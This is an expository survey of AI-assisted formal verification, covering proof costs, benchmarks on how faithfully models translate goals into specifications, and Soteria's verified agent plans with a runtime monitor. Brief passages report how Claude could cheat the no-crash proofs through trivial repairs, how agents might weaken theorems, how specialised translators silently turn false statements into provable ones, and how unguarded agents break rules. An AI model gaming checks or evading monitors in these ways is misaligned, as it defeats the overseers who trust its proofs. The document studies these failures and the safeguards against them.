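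In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues looked for a way to predict the size of a proof before anyone writes it. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and the two largest software projects in a public archive of Isabelle proofs. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of its statement, including the definitions the statement depends on.

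Suppose the statement "no invoice is paid twice" depends on 10 definitions. Adding the deadline, bank holidays and disputed invoices might bring the number to 30. By the square rule, the proof would then be about nine times as long. Each detail that brings the specification closer to what the company wants therefore also makes the proof longer. However, the rule describes proofs that people wrote in Isabelle, and it may not apply to proofs by language models, which tend to be much more long-winded.

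### What practitioners name as obstacles

In 2020 Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler published an online survey of 216 professionals from Europe and North America. The respondents considered formal methods useful and intended to use them more, but found them hard to use. Scalability, skills and education were the main challenges. The same year, Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol published answers from 130 prominent experts, including three Turing Award winners. Many of them named engineers' lack of training as an obstacle.

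Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users about large projects. Dafny, the verifier that Soteria also relies on, automates much of the proof and resembles an ordinary programming language, so its users should have had an easier time than the seL4 team. Mugnier and colleagues still say that developers rarely use such tools because of the effort involved.

None of these samples represents software developers in general. People who answer an online survey about formal methods probably have some interest in them, the experts had built careers on them, and the Dafny users had stuck with the tool long enough to become experienced. An engineer who tried a prover for a month and gave up is unlikely to appear in any of the three, so the obstacles are probably larger than the answers suggest. However, the two surveys from 2020 predate language models that can write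 long proofs. With these models, a company no longer needs an employee who can prove a theorem in Rocq, but it still needs one who can read the theorem.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem avoided most of the work of specification by reusing *fuzz tests*, which feed random data to software to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously on open-source libraries. Each test has a *harness*, a short program that passes the random data to some of the library's functions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 of these libraries. The properties concern the compiled code, so the proofs don't rely on the C compiler.

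Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the method works:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It inserts checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access, which might otherwise go unnoticed.
2. Software combines this program with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and Linux and generates the theorem to prove: for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally.
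3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude proves that one.

Claude could use the repairs to cheat, because a program changed to do nothing would never crash. The researchers therefore penalized repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logged and audited every repair.

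The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Tom Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. Some occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

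The theorem also guarantees that the program does not hang forever. It applies to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory. Claude could not prove some targets, and Anthropic has published their specifications so that others can try.

Specifying each library took almost no extra work, because its developers and testers had written the harness years earlier for another purpose, and software produced the theorem from it. People still had to get the models of the processor and the operating system right, but only once for all 239 harnesses.

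#### What a harness leaves out

Lim and colleagues argue that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification. Their example is a library that reads data in pieces. Its read function should never return more data than is left, but it mistakenly compares each request with the total length. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The second request starts at byte 40, where only 24 bytes are left, so the function reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so a proof that it never crashes is valid even though the library has this bug.

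Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with published proofs. On average, the fuzz harnesses called 22.1% of a library's functions. They then had AI agents write broader harnesses, which turn the input into any sequence of calls the library's rules permit. These called 89.3% of the functions on average. A person checked each harness against the documentation and did not have to rewrite any.

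Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each. An agent could presumably have produced harnesses for them, but the harnesses would have been too long for a person to review properly, and the researchers did not want to trust an unreviewed specification.

The broader harnesses are also harder to prove correct. A prover can follow a program with one fixed sequence of calls from start to finish, but arbitrary sequences require an invariant, such as "the current position never exceeds the length of the data", for every structure that the library keeps between calls. Lim and colleagues have released their harnesses as challenges for AI provers.

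#### Why an outcome goal costs more

The requirement "does not crash" means the same for an image library as for a compression library, and nobody has to ask the owner whether they want it. The rule "every approved invoice must be paid exactly once within 30 days" is specific to one company, and an agent can break it without crashing, for example by paying an invoice twice. Programmers call this a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that automated tools rarely notice such bugs because the rules they break often exist only implicitly.

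Some fuzz harnesses contain richer checks. A harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress it, and crash if the result differs from the original. Proving that this harness never crashes proves that compression loses nothing. The company could use the same method with a test that compares the money sent with the invoices approved. But somebody would first have to decide what counts as a payment and write that comparison, which is most of the work of specification.

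A published standard can also supply part of a specification. OpenNET reports that Anthropic used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for its data format. RFC 1950 already defined what a correct program must do, but the company has to define this for itself.

### Signal's guarantees in machine code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of properties that are closer to what users want. The messaging app Signal uses an encryption protocol meant to provide several guarantees. *Forward secrecy* means a thief who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. *Post-compromise security* means the conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft. *Authentication* means messages come from the person they appear to come from. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents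 the first proofs that connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used program.

AlphaProof Code separates writing specifications from searching for proofs. An agent drafts the specifications in Lean under human guidance. A formal description of AArch64, the instruction set used by most phones, defines what each machine instruction does. A team of agents then looks for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification, so an agent that gets stuck can't succeed by weakening the theorem.

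EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verification took four weeks and that the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. The proofs cover a small command-line program that uses Signal's code to set up two-person conversations and exchange messages. They leave out key generation and rely on assumptions about the underlying cryptography.

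To test whether the specifications were strong enough, the team put two old bugs back into the code and proved that each one violated a security theorem.

#### What a ratio of 1 to 250 means

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of AArch64. Dividing one by the other gives

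26,000 : 6,500,000 = 1 : 250.

A sceptical reader can check the 26,000 lines and skip the other 6.5 million. If the 26,000 are right and Lean's kernel works, the kernel would have rejected the proof if there were any mistake in the rest.

The ratio does not measure human effort, because a language model wrote the proofs. If the agents had written proofs twice as long, the ratio would have been 1 to 500, but people would have had no more to read. seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification and 200,000 lines of proof, a ratio of about 1 to 41, yet its proof took people years, while the Signal proofs took four weeks. The line count is also approximate. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announces the same work with "over three million lines".

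A better measure would be the hours people spent on the 26,000 lines. Someone who reviews 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read them once. Writing a line of specification may take much longer than reading it, especially if the line settles a question nobody had asked before. But later projects can reuse the trusted lines that describe AArch64 when they verify other programs.

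### Where the human time goes now

Cryptography offers the clearest figures because a government agency or standards body usually publishes exactly what each algorithm must compute. Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt protects Windows, among other products. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of SymCrypt and related experimental code with 237,000 lines of Lean. At first, one part of one algorithm took them about six months. Now an agent needs about a week to formalize, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm, and people need a few days to review the result. Ho and colleagues don't calculate a speed-up because their tools and the agents both improved during the project.

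The agents also help translate the standards into Lean, but experts still design and review the translation. Ho and colleagues keep the formal version in the same order as the published text, line by line where possible, so that a reviewer can compare the two side by side. They also run the formal version on official test data and prove facts that should follow if it is right, such as that decryption undoes encryption.

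*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that its system, CryptoProver, verified a production library in 11.4 hours for $466.99. At $100 an hour, that would pay a specialist for less than five hours. The cost doesn't include the time people spent writing what CryptoProver started with, which was contracts for the library's public functions and a collection of trusted mathematical facts.

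Other projects report smaller or less precise savings. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that AI agents wrote and verified, reports that costs fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, describes an AI-assisted proof about part of the Move programming language. The proof took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months, making it four to five times faster. Nobody did the proof without AI for comparison, so that figure depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

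| Work | Where the specification came from | Who wrote the proof | Time or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The team wrote it | People | About 25 person-years, including design and code |
| No-crash proofs | Software generated it from existing tests | Claude | A few weeks |
| Signal | An agent drafted it with human guidance | Agents | Four weeks |
| One more SymCrypt algorithm | Agents and experts formalized a published standard | Agents | About a week, plus a few days of human review |
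| CryptoProver's library | People supplied the public contracts | An agent | 11.4 hours and 466.99 dollars |

*The Prover Is the Judge* concludes that an agent can achieve only what it gets feedback on. This explains why the cost of proof has fallen so much faster than the cost of specification. When a proof attempt fails, the checker identifies the step that doesn't work, and the agent can try thousands of variations without human help. But the checker can't detect that a specification uses "invoice" where the company meant "debt". Only someone who knows the company can supply that feedback, and people respond more slowly than a checker and have other work to do.

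Lim and colleagues conclude that the difficulty has moved from how to prove something to deciding what to prove. The figures for SymCrypt and CryptoProver support this but don't settle it, because none of them compares the hours people spent on specification with those they spent on proof. Agents now also draft specifications, as they did for Signal and for the broader harnesses, which reduces the work of writing specifications but not the work of checking whether they are faithful. Lim and colleagues' own challenges also show that proof is still difficult when the theorem covers every permitted use of a library.

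The claim is most convincing when current agents can already produce the proof, as they probably can for the invoice routine. That proof needs only a few invariants, which earlier sections stated in a few lines. It would take several conversations with the finance department and the bank to decide what counts as a payment, how long the bank keeps its keys, and what to do when the account is empty.

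### When the goal changes

Suppose the company shortens its deadline from 30 days to 20. With 1 day for the record to appear and 4 for the bank, the agent now has 15 days to send the order instead of 25. Somebody changes two numbers, and the proof probably succeeds again without further work.

Adding a rule that the agent must not pay disputed invoices takes much more work, although the rule fits in one short sentence. The company has to decide who can declare a dispute, where the agent will see it, and whether the 30 days keep running during the dispute. If a payment order is already on its way to the bank when the dispute arrives, the agent may be unable to obey the rule. The model then needs a new variable, and each step that sends money needs a new condition and a new proof.

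Refinement limits the new proof work after a low-level change, such as a new database, but a change to the top-level goal can affect every level below it.

Before agents could write proofs, keeping them up to date was also a heavy burden. Ho and colleagues describe how frequent code changes and tool updates forced people to make tedious repairs to proofs, and report that agents now do much of this work. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents ported CompCert, a verified compiler, from another proof assistant to Lean in six weeks. The agents had the original to work from, so nobody had to decide again what a correct compiler should do.

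Proofs about machine code need repairs especially often because the theorem is about the exact instructions, which a new compiler version can change even if the source code stays the same. Raising Anthropic's 64 MB limit also requires generating a new theorem and repeating the proof. When two programs share a library, proving the library correct once and reusing the result would save money. Lim and colleagues list this among the improvements the method still needs, along with a lower cost of running the model.

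When the code changes, the old proof no longer fits and the checker rejects it, so there is at least a warning. If the finance department changes its policy without telling anyone, the proof remains valid and the agent keeps following the old policy. To catch this, the company needs someone whose job is to compare the specification with current policy, perhaps every quarter.

The cost of a specification matters less the more often the agent uses it. If a specialist charges 800 dollars for a day spent on the specification and the agent then uses it to pay 1,000 invoices, the specification costs 80 cents per invoice. If the agent will carry out the specified task only once, that task costs the full 800 dollars to specify, even if the proof is free.

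## Experiments on turning stated goals into formal ones

A specification drafted by a language model is useful only if it is *faithful*, that is, if it means what the original text meant. A verifier can't establish this, so researchers have set up tests for which they know the right answer, or at least some cases that a right answer must handle correctly.

### Planning problems from plain English

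Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. Their main evidence is two models' scores on a single benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tests translation from English into the planning language PDDL. GPT-4o's translations were semantically correct 24.8% of the time without extra training, and Gemma 2 27B's were correct 34.2% of the time after training on examples of the task.

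Each model received a PDDL description of the available actions and an English description of a starting situation and a goal, such as inverting a stack of blocks. It then had to write the corresponding planning problem. A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's problems, and a planner could solve 94.4% of them, but most of the resulting plans solved a different problem from the one described in English.

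Many different PDDL files can express the same problem, so Zuo and colleagues compared graphs instead of text. They turned each file and its reference into graphs of objects and facts, added every fact that must hold whenever the goal does, and tested whether the graphs matched after renaming objects. They proved that two files pass this test exactly when their problems are equivalent.

Many of the errors had little to do with the goal. In two domains that have no types, the models kept declaring types for the objects, and their accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations. The 24.8% therefore understates how often GPT-4o interpreted the task correctly. GPT-4o is also more than two years old.

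Newer models do much better on a narrower task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo and Chrpa, 2026) tested six models on translating goals that video game testers had written informally. All six got more than 92% right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 96%. The models had to write only the goal, not the whole problem, so the difference between the two studies' results doesn't measure progress on the same task. Even at 96%, an agent that receives 50 goals a day would start work on about two mistranslated goals.

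*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos et al., 2026) returns to generating complete problems. Its system accepts a problem only if it fits the domain, a planner solves it, a validator confirms the plan, and a language model finds no mismatch with the text. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the system often accepted a large share of problems, but agreement with the reference answers varied more. Acceptance and agreement differed most on problems involving time and quantities, which the invoice goal also involves. For many domains, however, Rosa and colleagues could compare only the listed objects and facts, so a correct problem written differently may have counted as a mismatch.

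### How a false claim becomes provable

Most benchmarks contain only correct statements, so a system that turns any text into something provable can score well. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) also tested false statements in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had marked as free of errors, and had a language model alter each step to make it false. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. Cornish and colleagues call it *error induction* when a true step becomes a false statement, and *silent correction* when a false step becomes a true one.

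One original step was that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 45. This is right, since 3^(*x*+2) = 3^*x* · 3² = 5 · 9. In a second version of the benchmark, which uses fixed rules to alter the steps, the 45 became 51. Kimina, a model trained to write Lean statements, translated the false step as:

For every natural number *x*, if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51.

The powers of 3 with natural exponents are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. (The real solution is about 1.46.) Since no *x* satisfies the condition, the statement has no counterexample. It is therefore *vacuously true*, and Lean accepts a proof of it. Lean would also accept a proof with 52 in place of 51. When Kimina translated the original step with 45, it correctly declared *x* a real number.

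All four specialized systems often corrected false steps silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, did this more often than the other three on the three harder sets of problems. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is because developers train the specialized systems to produce statements that lead to successful proofs.

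The same bias appears when people use such a system. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate roughly ten times as high. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the tool tended to repair it, which hides the mistake from the student.

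The invoice goal could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model decides to represent amounts as natural numbers of euros and writes:

For every invoice *i* and every natural number *a*, if *i* is approved and its amount is *a* euros, then *i* is paid exactly once within 30 days.

For an invoice of 400 euros, *a* is 400 and the formula requires one payment. For an invoice of 399.50 euros, no natural number *a* fits, so the formula requires nothing. The agent could pay this invoice twice or never, and the proof would still be valid. If every invoice included some cents, the formula would allow any behaviour.

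Developers can check for vacuous specifications by using a prover to look for a case that satisfies all the conditions. This check finds the fault in Kimina's statement, where no such case exists, but misses the fault in the invoice formula, because the 400-euro invoice satisfies the conditions. A better check is to try to prove that *every* approved invoice satisfies the conditions for some *a*. The proof fails for the invoice of 399.50 euros.

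The method of Cornish and colleagues also misses some faults. A system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1 would pass, even though it preserved only whether each step was true. Cornish and colleagues therefore present their scores as a lower bound on how often a system is unfaithful.

### Textbook theorems that compile

In Lean, a statement *compiles* if every term in it is defined and has the right type. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often a statement compiles but has the wrong meaning. They collected 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks and tested eight systems on translating them into Lean. They had no reference translations, so they accepted a translation if it compiled and the language models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

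Their own agent, which uses GPT-5.2 and can run Lean and search its library, got 87.2% of the statements to compile, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. (Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5% and 60.5% for this agent, probably from an earlier version of the paper.) Three people then reviewed all 67 statements that compiled but were rejected by the judges. The majority found real errors in 54 and considered the other 13 faithful. At least 54 of the 227 translations, or 23.8%, were therefore valid Lean with the wrong meaning.

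Some of these errors are hard to see. One textbook statement is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's version looks like a word-for-word translation. But Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse in the textbook sense as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity.

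Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with and without its tools. On average, access to Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from statements that failed the faithfulness test. With this access, 82.9% of the agent's translations passed when it finished in one or two steps, compared with 11.5% when it took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably take more steps, which would explain part of the difference. Still, a long series of repairs is a reason to read the resulting translation carefully.

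GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have closed most of this gap. In one attempt without tools, they got 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements to compile, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% for each model. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors, and most of the rest to GPT-5.2 rejecting correct but unusual translations. However, Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. The review also missed about one error in six on translations that people had already labelled.

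As translations improve, a smaller share of a judge's rejections are justified. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong specifications and 10% of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 specifications are wrong, it rejects 270 wrong ones and 70 correct ones, so most rejections are justified. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 wrong ones and 99 correct ones. People who check all 108 may soon stop taking the rejections seriously.

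### Weak postconditions and missing assumptions

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had agents write contracts, each made up of a precondition and a postcondition, for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The agents used Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and received three sample cases per problem. The researchers then ran each contract on hidden test cases, about 230 per problem on average. The contract had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs.

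A contract counted as correct only if it passed every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct contracts for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their contracts didn't compile. Writing a contract was often harder than solving the problem. In a sample of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written an incorrect contract, it wrote a correct Python program for 153.

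Agarwal and colleagues use a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list to illustrate the typical faults. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that only requires the returned position to contain 20 is a *weak postcondition*, because it would also accept wrong results such as position 3. A precondition that doesn't require the list to be sorted has a *missing input assumption*. The opposite mistake is to require each number to be larger than the one before, which would exclude this valid list.

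Missing assumptions tend to show up during the proof, because a fast search that needs sorted lists can't be proved correct for unsorted ones. They cause more trouble if a plan relies on the contract before anyone has proved the routine correct. *VERINA* (2025) gives an example in which a model wrote the precondition "True", so a plan could have passed the routine any input. Weak postconditions and excessive assumptions make a proof easier, so a successful proof doesn't reveal them.

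A model may also copy a bug from the code into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), three models wrote specifications for programs with known faults. A verifier usually rejected the faulty program. When it didn't, this was more often because the specification had copied the fault than because it was too weak. For GPT-5.5, copying accounted for 82% of these cases. De Millo and colleagues warned about this lack of independence between specification and program. A company could reduce the risk by having one model write the specification from the instruction alone, before any plan exists.

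### Models of real systems

A proof about an agent also needs a model of the systems the agent uses, and language models can draft one from source code. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests how well they do this in TLA+, the specification language that Amazon's engineers use. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article by the benchmark's developers, reports results for newer models on eleven systems, from simple locks to distributed databases. Nearly all the specifications were syntactically correct, but the leading models averaged only about 46% on conformance to the code and 41% on the properties the specification should satisfy.

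To measure conformance, the researchers record real runs and cut them into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. A model checker then tests whether the specification allows each step. In a specification by Claude Sonnet of how ZooKeeper servers elect a leader, two actions failed:

- When a server changes its vote, ZooKeeper replaces the old vote. The specification kept both, so a later count could include a vote that no longer existed.
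- When a message arrives from a later round, ZooKeeper first moves to that round and then processes the message. The specification ignored such messages, although they occur in every election.

A safety proof still holds if the model allows more behaviour than the real system has, but if the model leaves out real behaviour, the proof can succeed while the system fails. Both ZooKeeper faults carry this risk, because the specification rules out steps that the real servers take.

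Agents that can explore the code and test their own drafts do much better. SIGOPS reports that Specula, an agent by the same team, achieves full scores on conformance and properties for all the current systems. However, the conformance test covers only what happened in the recorded runs. In one run, a lock never performed one of its actions, so the run provided no evidence about that action. Full conformance also does not show that the system does what people want, since an exact model of an invoice agent that pays twice would include the second payment.

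### Checks and what they catch

*Positive and negative examples* can show that a goal is wrong. For the invoice agent, an example is a short history with a verdict, such as "399.50 euros, approved on day 0, paid on days 10 and 11: reject". The formula with natural numbers accepts this history, which reveals the fault. Negative examples matter most here, since with only positive ones GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% on the contest problems instead of 57.8%. For wrong outputs, *VerusEval* (2026) also requires that the contract accept the input, because a contract could otherwise pass the test by excluding a valid input. Examples have to come from someone who knows what the company wants, and they cover only the cases that person thinks of.

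*Mutation* means making a deliberate change and checking whether the result changes as it should. Cornish and colleagues changed the text, and Fonseca and colleagues changed the program when they audited IronFleet. One can also change the specification. If replacing "exactly once" with "at least once" doesn't change the verdict on any example, the set lacks an example that distinguishes the two. Mutation is good at finding weak or vacuous conditions, but it can't reveal that a precise formula about invoices should have been about debts.

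Running the model and the program on the same inputs detects only errors in the model. Tolmach and Klaus note that this method works for any model a computer can execute but doesn't prove that the model and the program are equivalent.

A second language model can compare the formula with the text, but its reliability varies. In 2025, a judge in *Text2World* was right about errors in PDDL action descriptions only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own contracts for the contest problems, it passed 49 (26%) of 191 that had failed a test. The two judges that Zhang and colleagues combined did better, and an expert agreed with 67 of 70 translations they had accepted. None of these judges can check whether the text itself describes what the user wants.

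*Clause-by-clause human review* can catch errors in a goal that nobody anticipated. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), at least two researchers independently compared the conditions a model had written with the original ones and recorded whether each was equivalent, stronger or weaker. A finance manager could do the same for the invoice goal, with a specialist explaining each clause.

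Reviewers make mistakes too. On the hardest translations in the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. The majority also overlooked two errors that Lean later confirmed, including a missing condition without which the statement was false. A specification that controls payments therefore merits review by two people working separately, who then discuss every clause on which they disagree.

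| Check | Can it catch a wrong goal? | Can it catch a wrong model? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative examples | Yes, if someone who knows the intent supplies the verdicts | Only if the examples come from the real system | Cases nobody thought of |
| Mutation | Partly: weak or vacuous conditions | No | A precise formula about the wrong thing |
| Running model and program on the same inputs | No | Yes | Behaviour that no run includes |
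| A second language model | Yes, where the formula departs from the text | Yes, if it also gets the code | Subtle errors, and a text that is itself wrong |
| Clause-by-clause human review | Yes, including faults in the original text | Yes, if the reviewer knows the real system | Definitions with unexpected meanings |

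## Experiments with language-model agents whose plans are checked

A company that has agreed on a specification can use it to check an agent's plan before the agent acts and each action as the agent goes along. Soteria does both. He et al. also measured separately whether the agents followed the rules and whether they did what the user had asked, so their results show how far following the rules helps agents do what the user asked.

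### From a policy document to a checked plan

Before Soteria can handle requests in a domain such as airline bookings, it needs contracts for the tools, formal rules taken from the company's policy document, and sub-plans for standard procedures. A language model drafts the contracts and rules. Then He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause and added formulas for rules the model had missed, if a program could check them from the record of tool calls. This took a few hours for each of their three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. While auditing the results, they corrected some formulas and added more.

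When a request comes in, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language. The result is a graph with guards on its edges, which He and colleagues call a *guarded transition system*. Each path ends in an accepting state if the agent has finished the task, or in a halting state if the agent can't safely continue. Soteria rejects plans with loops, so every path ends after a limited number of steps. For example, the invoice agent couldn't plan to retry until the bank replied, and the planner would have to write out a fixed number of attempts instead.

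A plan can call a sub-plan as if it were a tool. Given the request "cancel my reservation and refund me", the planner combines a cancellation sub-plan with a refund sub-plan. Soteria verifies each sub-plan separately, and the proof about the larger plan uses only the sub-plans' contracts, as in compositional refinement.

Dafny must first prove that every tool call satisfies its precondition (the *contract check*) and that the plan never gets stuck (the *progress check*). For these proofs, Soteria adds each move's guard and its tool's postcondition to the facts already established. The progress check also rules out branches that can never run. A third check, for *policy compliance*, requires every path through the plan to satisfy every rule.

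The policy check depends on what happened earlier in the plan, so Soteria adds variables that exist only in the proof. They record the step numbers, the calls with their arguments and results, and which tool results went into each value. Because the sources of each value are recorded, a rule can require that a refund amount comes from a reservation the agent has looked up, which prevents a plan from using an amount the language model made up.

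### The missing flown-status check

As a formal rule, the airline's ban on cancelling a partly flown trip becomes:

For every call *c* to Cancel, there is an earlier call *c′* to NotFlown for the same reservation, and *c′* returned "true".

The faulty cancellation plan never calls NotFlown. The table follows the log along its two paths.

| State | What the plan does | Cancel calls so far | NotFlown calls so far |
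|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetches the reservation | 0 | 0 |
| Check age | Calculates the hours since booking | 0 | 0 |
| Check rules | Goes to "Cancel" if the hours are 24 or less, otherwise to "Not permitted" | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel | Cancels the reservation | 1 | 0 |
| Done | Ends | 1 | 0 |
| Not permitted | Ends | 0 | 0 |

The plan passes the progress check. For the policy check, Dafny tests the rule at both points where the plan can end. At "Not permitted" there are no Cancel calls, so the rule holds. At "Done" there is one Cancel call with no NotFlown call before it, so the proof fails, and Soteria sends the planner the name of the rule.

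Repairing the plan requires both a call to NotFlown and a branch that leads to "Not permitted" when the call returns "false", because the result isn't known in advance and the rule has to hold on every path. The planner gets up to eight retries. If none of them passes all the checks, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove.

The agent sees the plan as a flowchart, and branches are removed as results rule them out. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, for example, the branch for cancelling disappears. By default, the agent may depart from the flowchart, for example to look up a second reservation that the customer has mentioned. A program called a *runtime monitor* checks every proposed call against the contracts and rules before the agent makes it. The monitor blocks any call that would break one and gives the agent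 the reason. After each call, it checks the tool's postcondition and stops the task if it is false, because the proof relied on it being true.

Blocking actions can't enforce every rule. For example, one benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent writes the file, it hasn't broken the rule yet, so there is nothing for the monitor to block. Soteria handles such rules by requiring the later step on every accepting path of the plan and checking for missing steps when the task ends.

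### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer. They also tested it on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs with files, documents and a command line. They used four language models, with one attempt per task. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

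In all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, Soteria's agents broke no rules and had the highest success rate. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

| Benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without violations, no guardrail | Completed without violations, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
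| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On Toolathlon, the unguarded agent completed 13 of the 43 tasks and broke a rule in 8 of those. Soteria's agent completed only 8 tasks, so a user who cared only about getting the work done would have been better off without Soteria. Whether enforcing the rules is worth completing fewer tasks depends on the rules, and many of Toolathlon's describe good habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it. In one unguarded run, Gemini 3 Flash broke three rules with two calls, one to fetch a list of experiments and one to write a results file, but none of the violations shows that the file was wrong.

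In retail, the unguarded agent completed 61 tasks, 8 of them with violations, while Soteria's agent completed 103. Avoiding violations can therefore account for at most 8 of the 50 additional successes. Most of the others were tasks that the unguarded agent never finished. In one, a customer wanted to exchange an item. The unguarded agent identified the customer, the order and the product in 11 calls, then transferred the customer to a human. With Soteria, the same model made the exchange. When a task required changing the shop's data, the unguarded agent made the expected kind of change in 57% of cases, and Soteria's agent did so in all of them.

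The retail gain seems to come mostly from giving the agent a procedure to follow. The competing systems had the same policy documents but no library of sub-plans, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of good instructions from the benefit of proving something about them.

### What each part contributed

He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of each part by adding the parts one at a time, using two of the smaller models on the airline tasks.

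| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks without violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: tasks without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| Verification added | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| Runtime monitor added | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

With 50 tasks, the rise from 44% to 46% is a single task. Verification helped so little because the agent can still depart from a plan that has been proved correct. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed in 65 of 68 attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them. Yet before the monitor was added, the agent still broke a rule in 10 of the 50 tasks.

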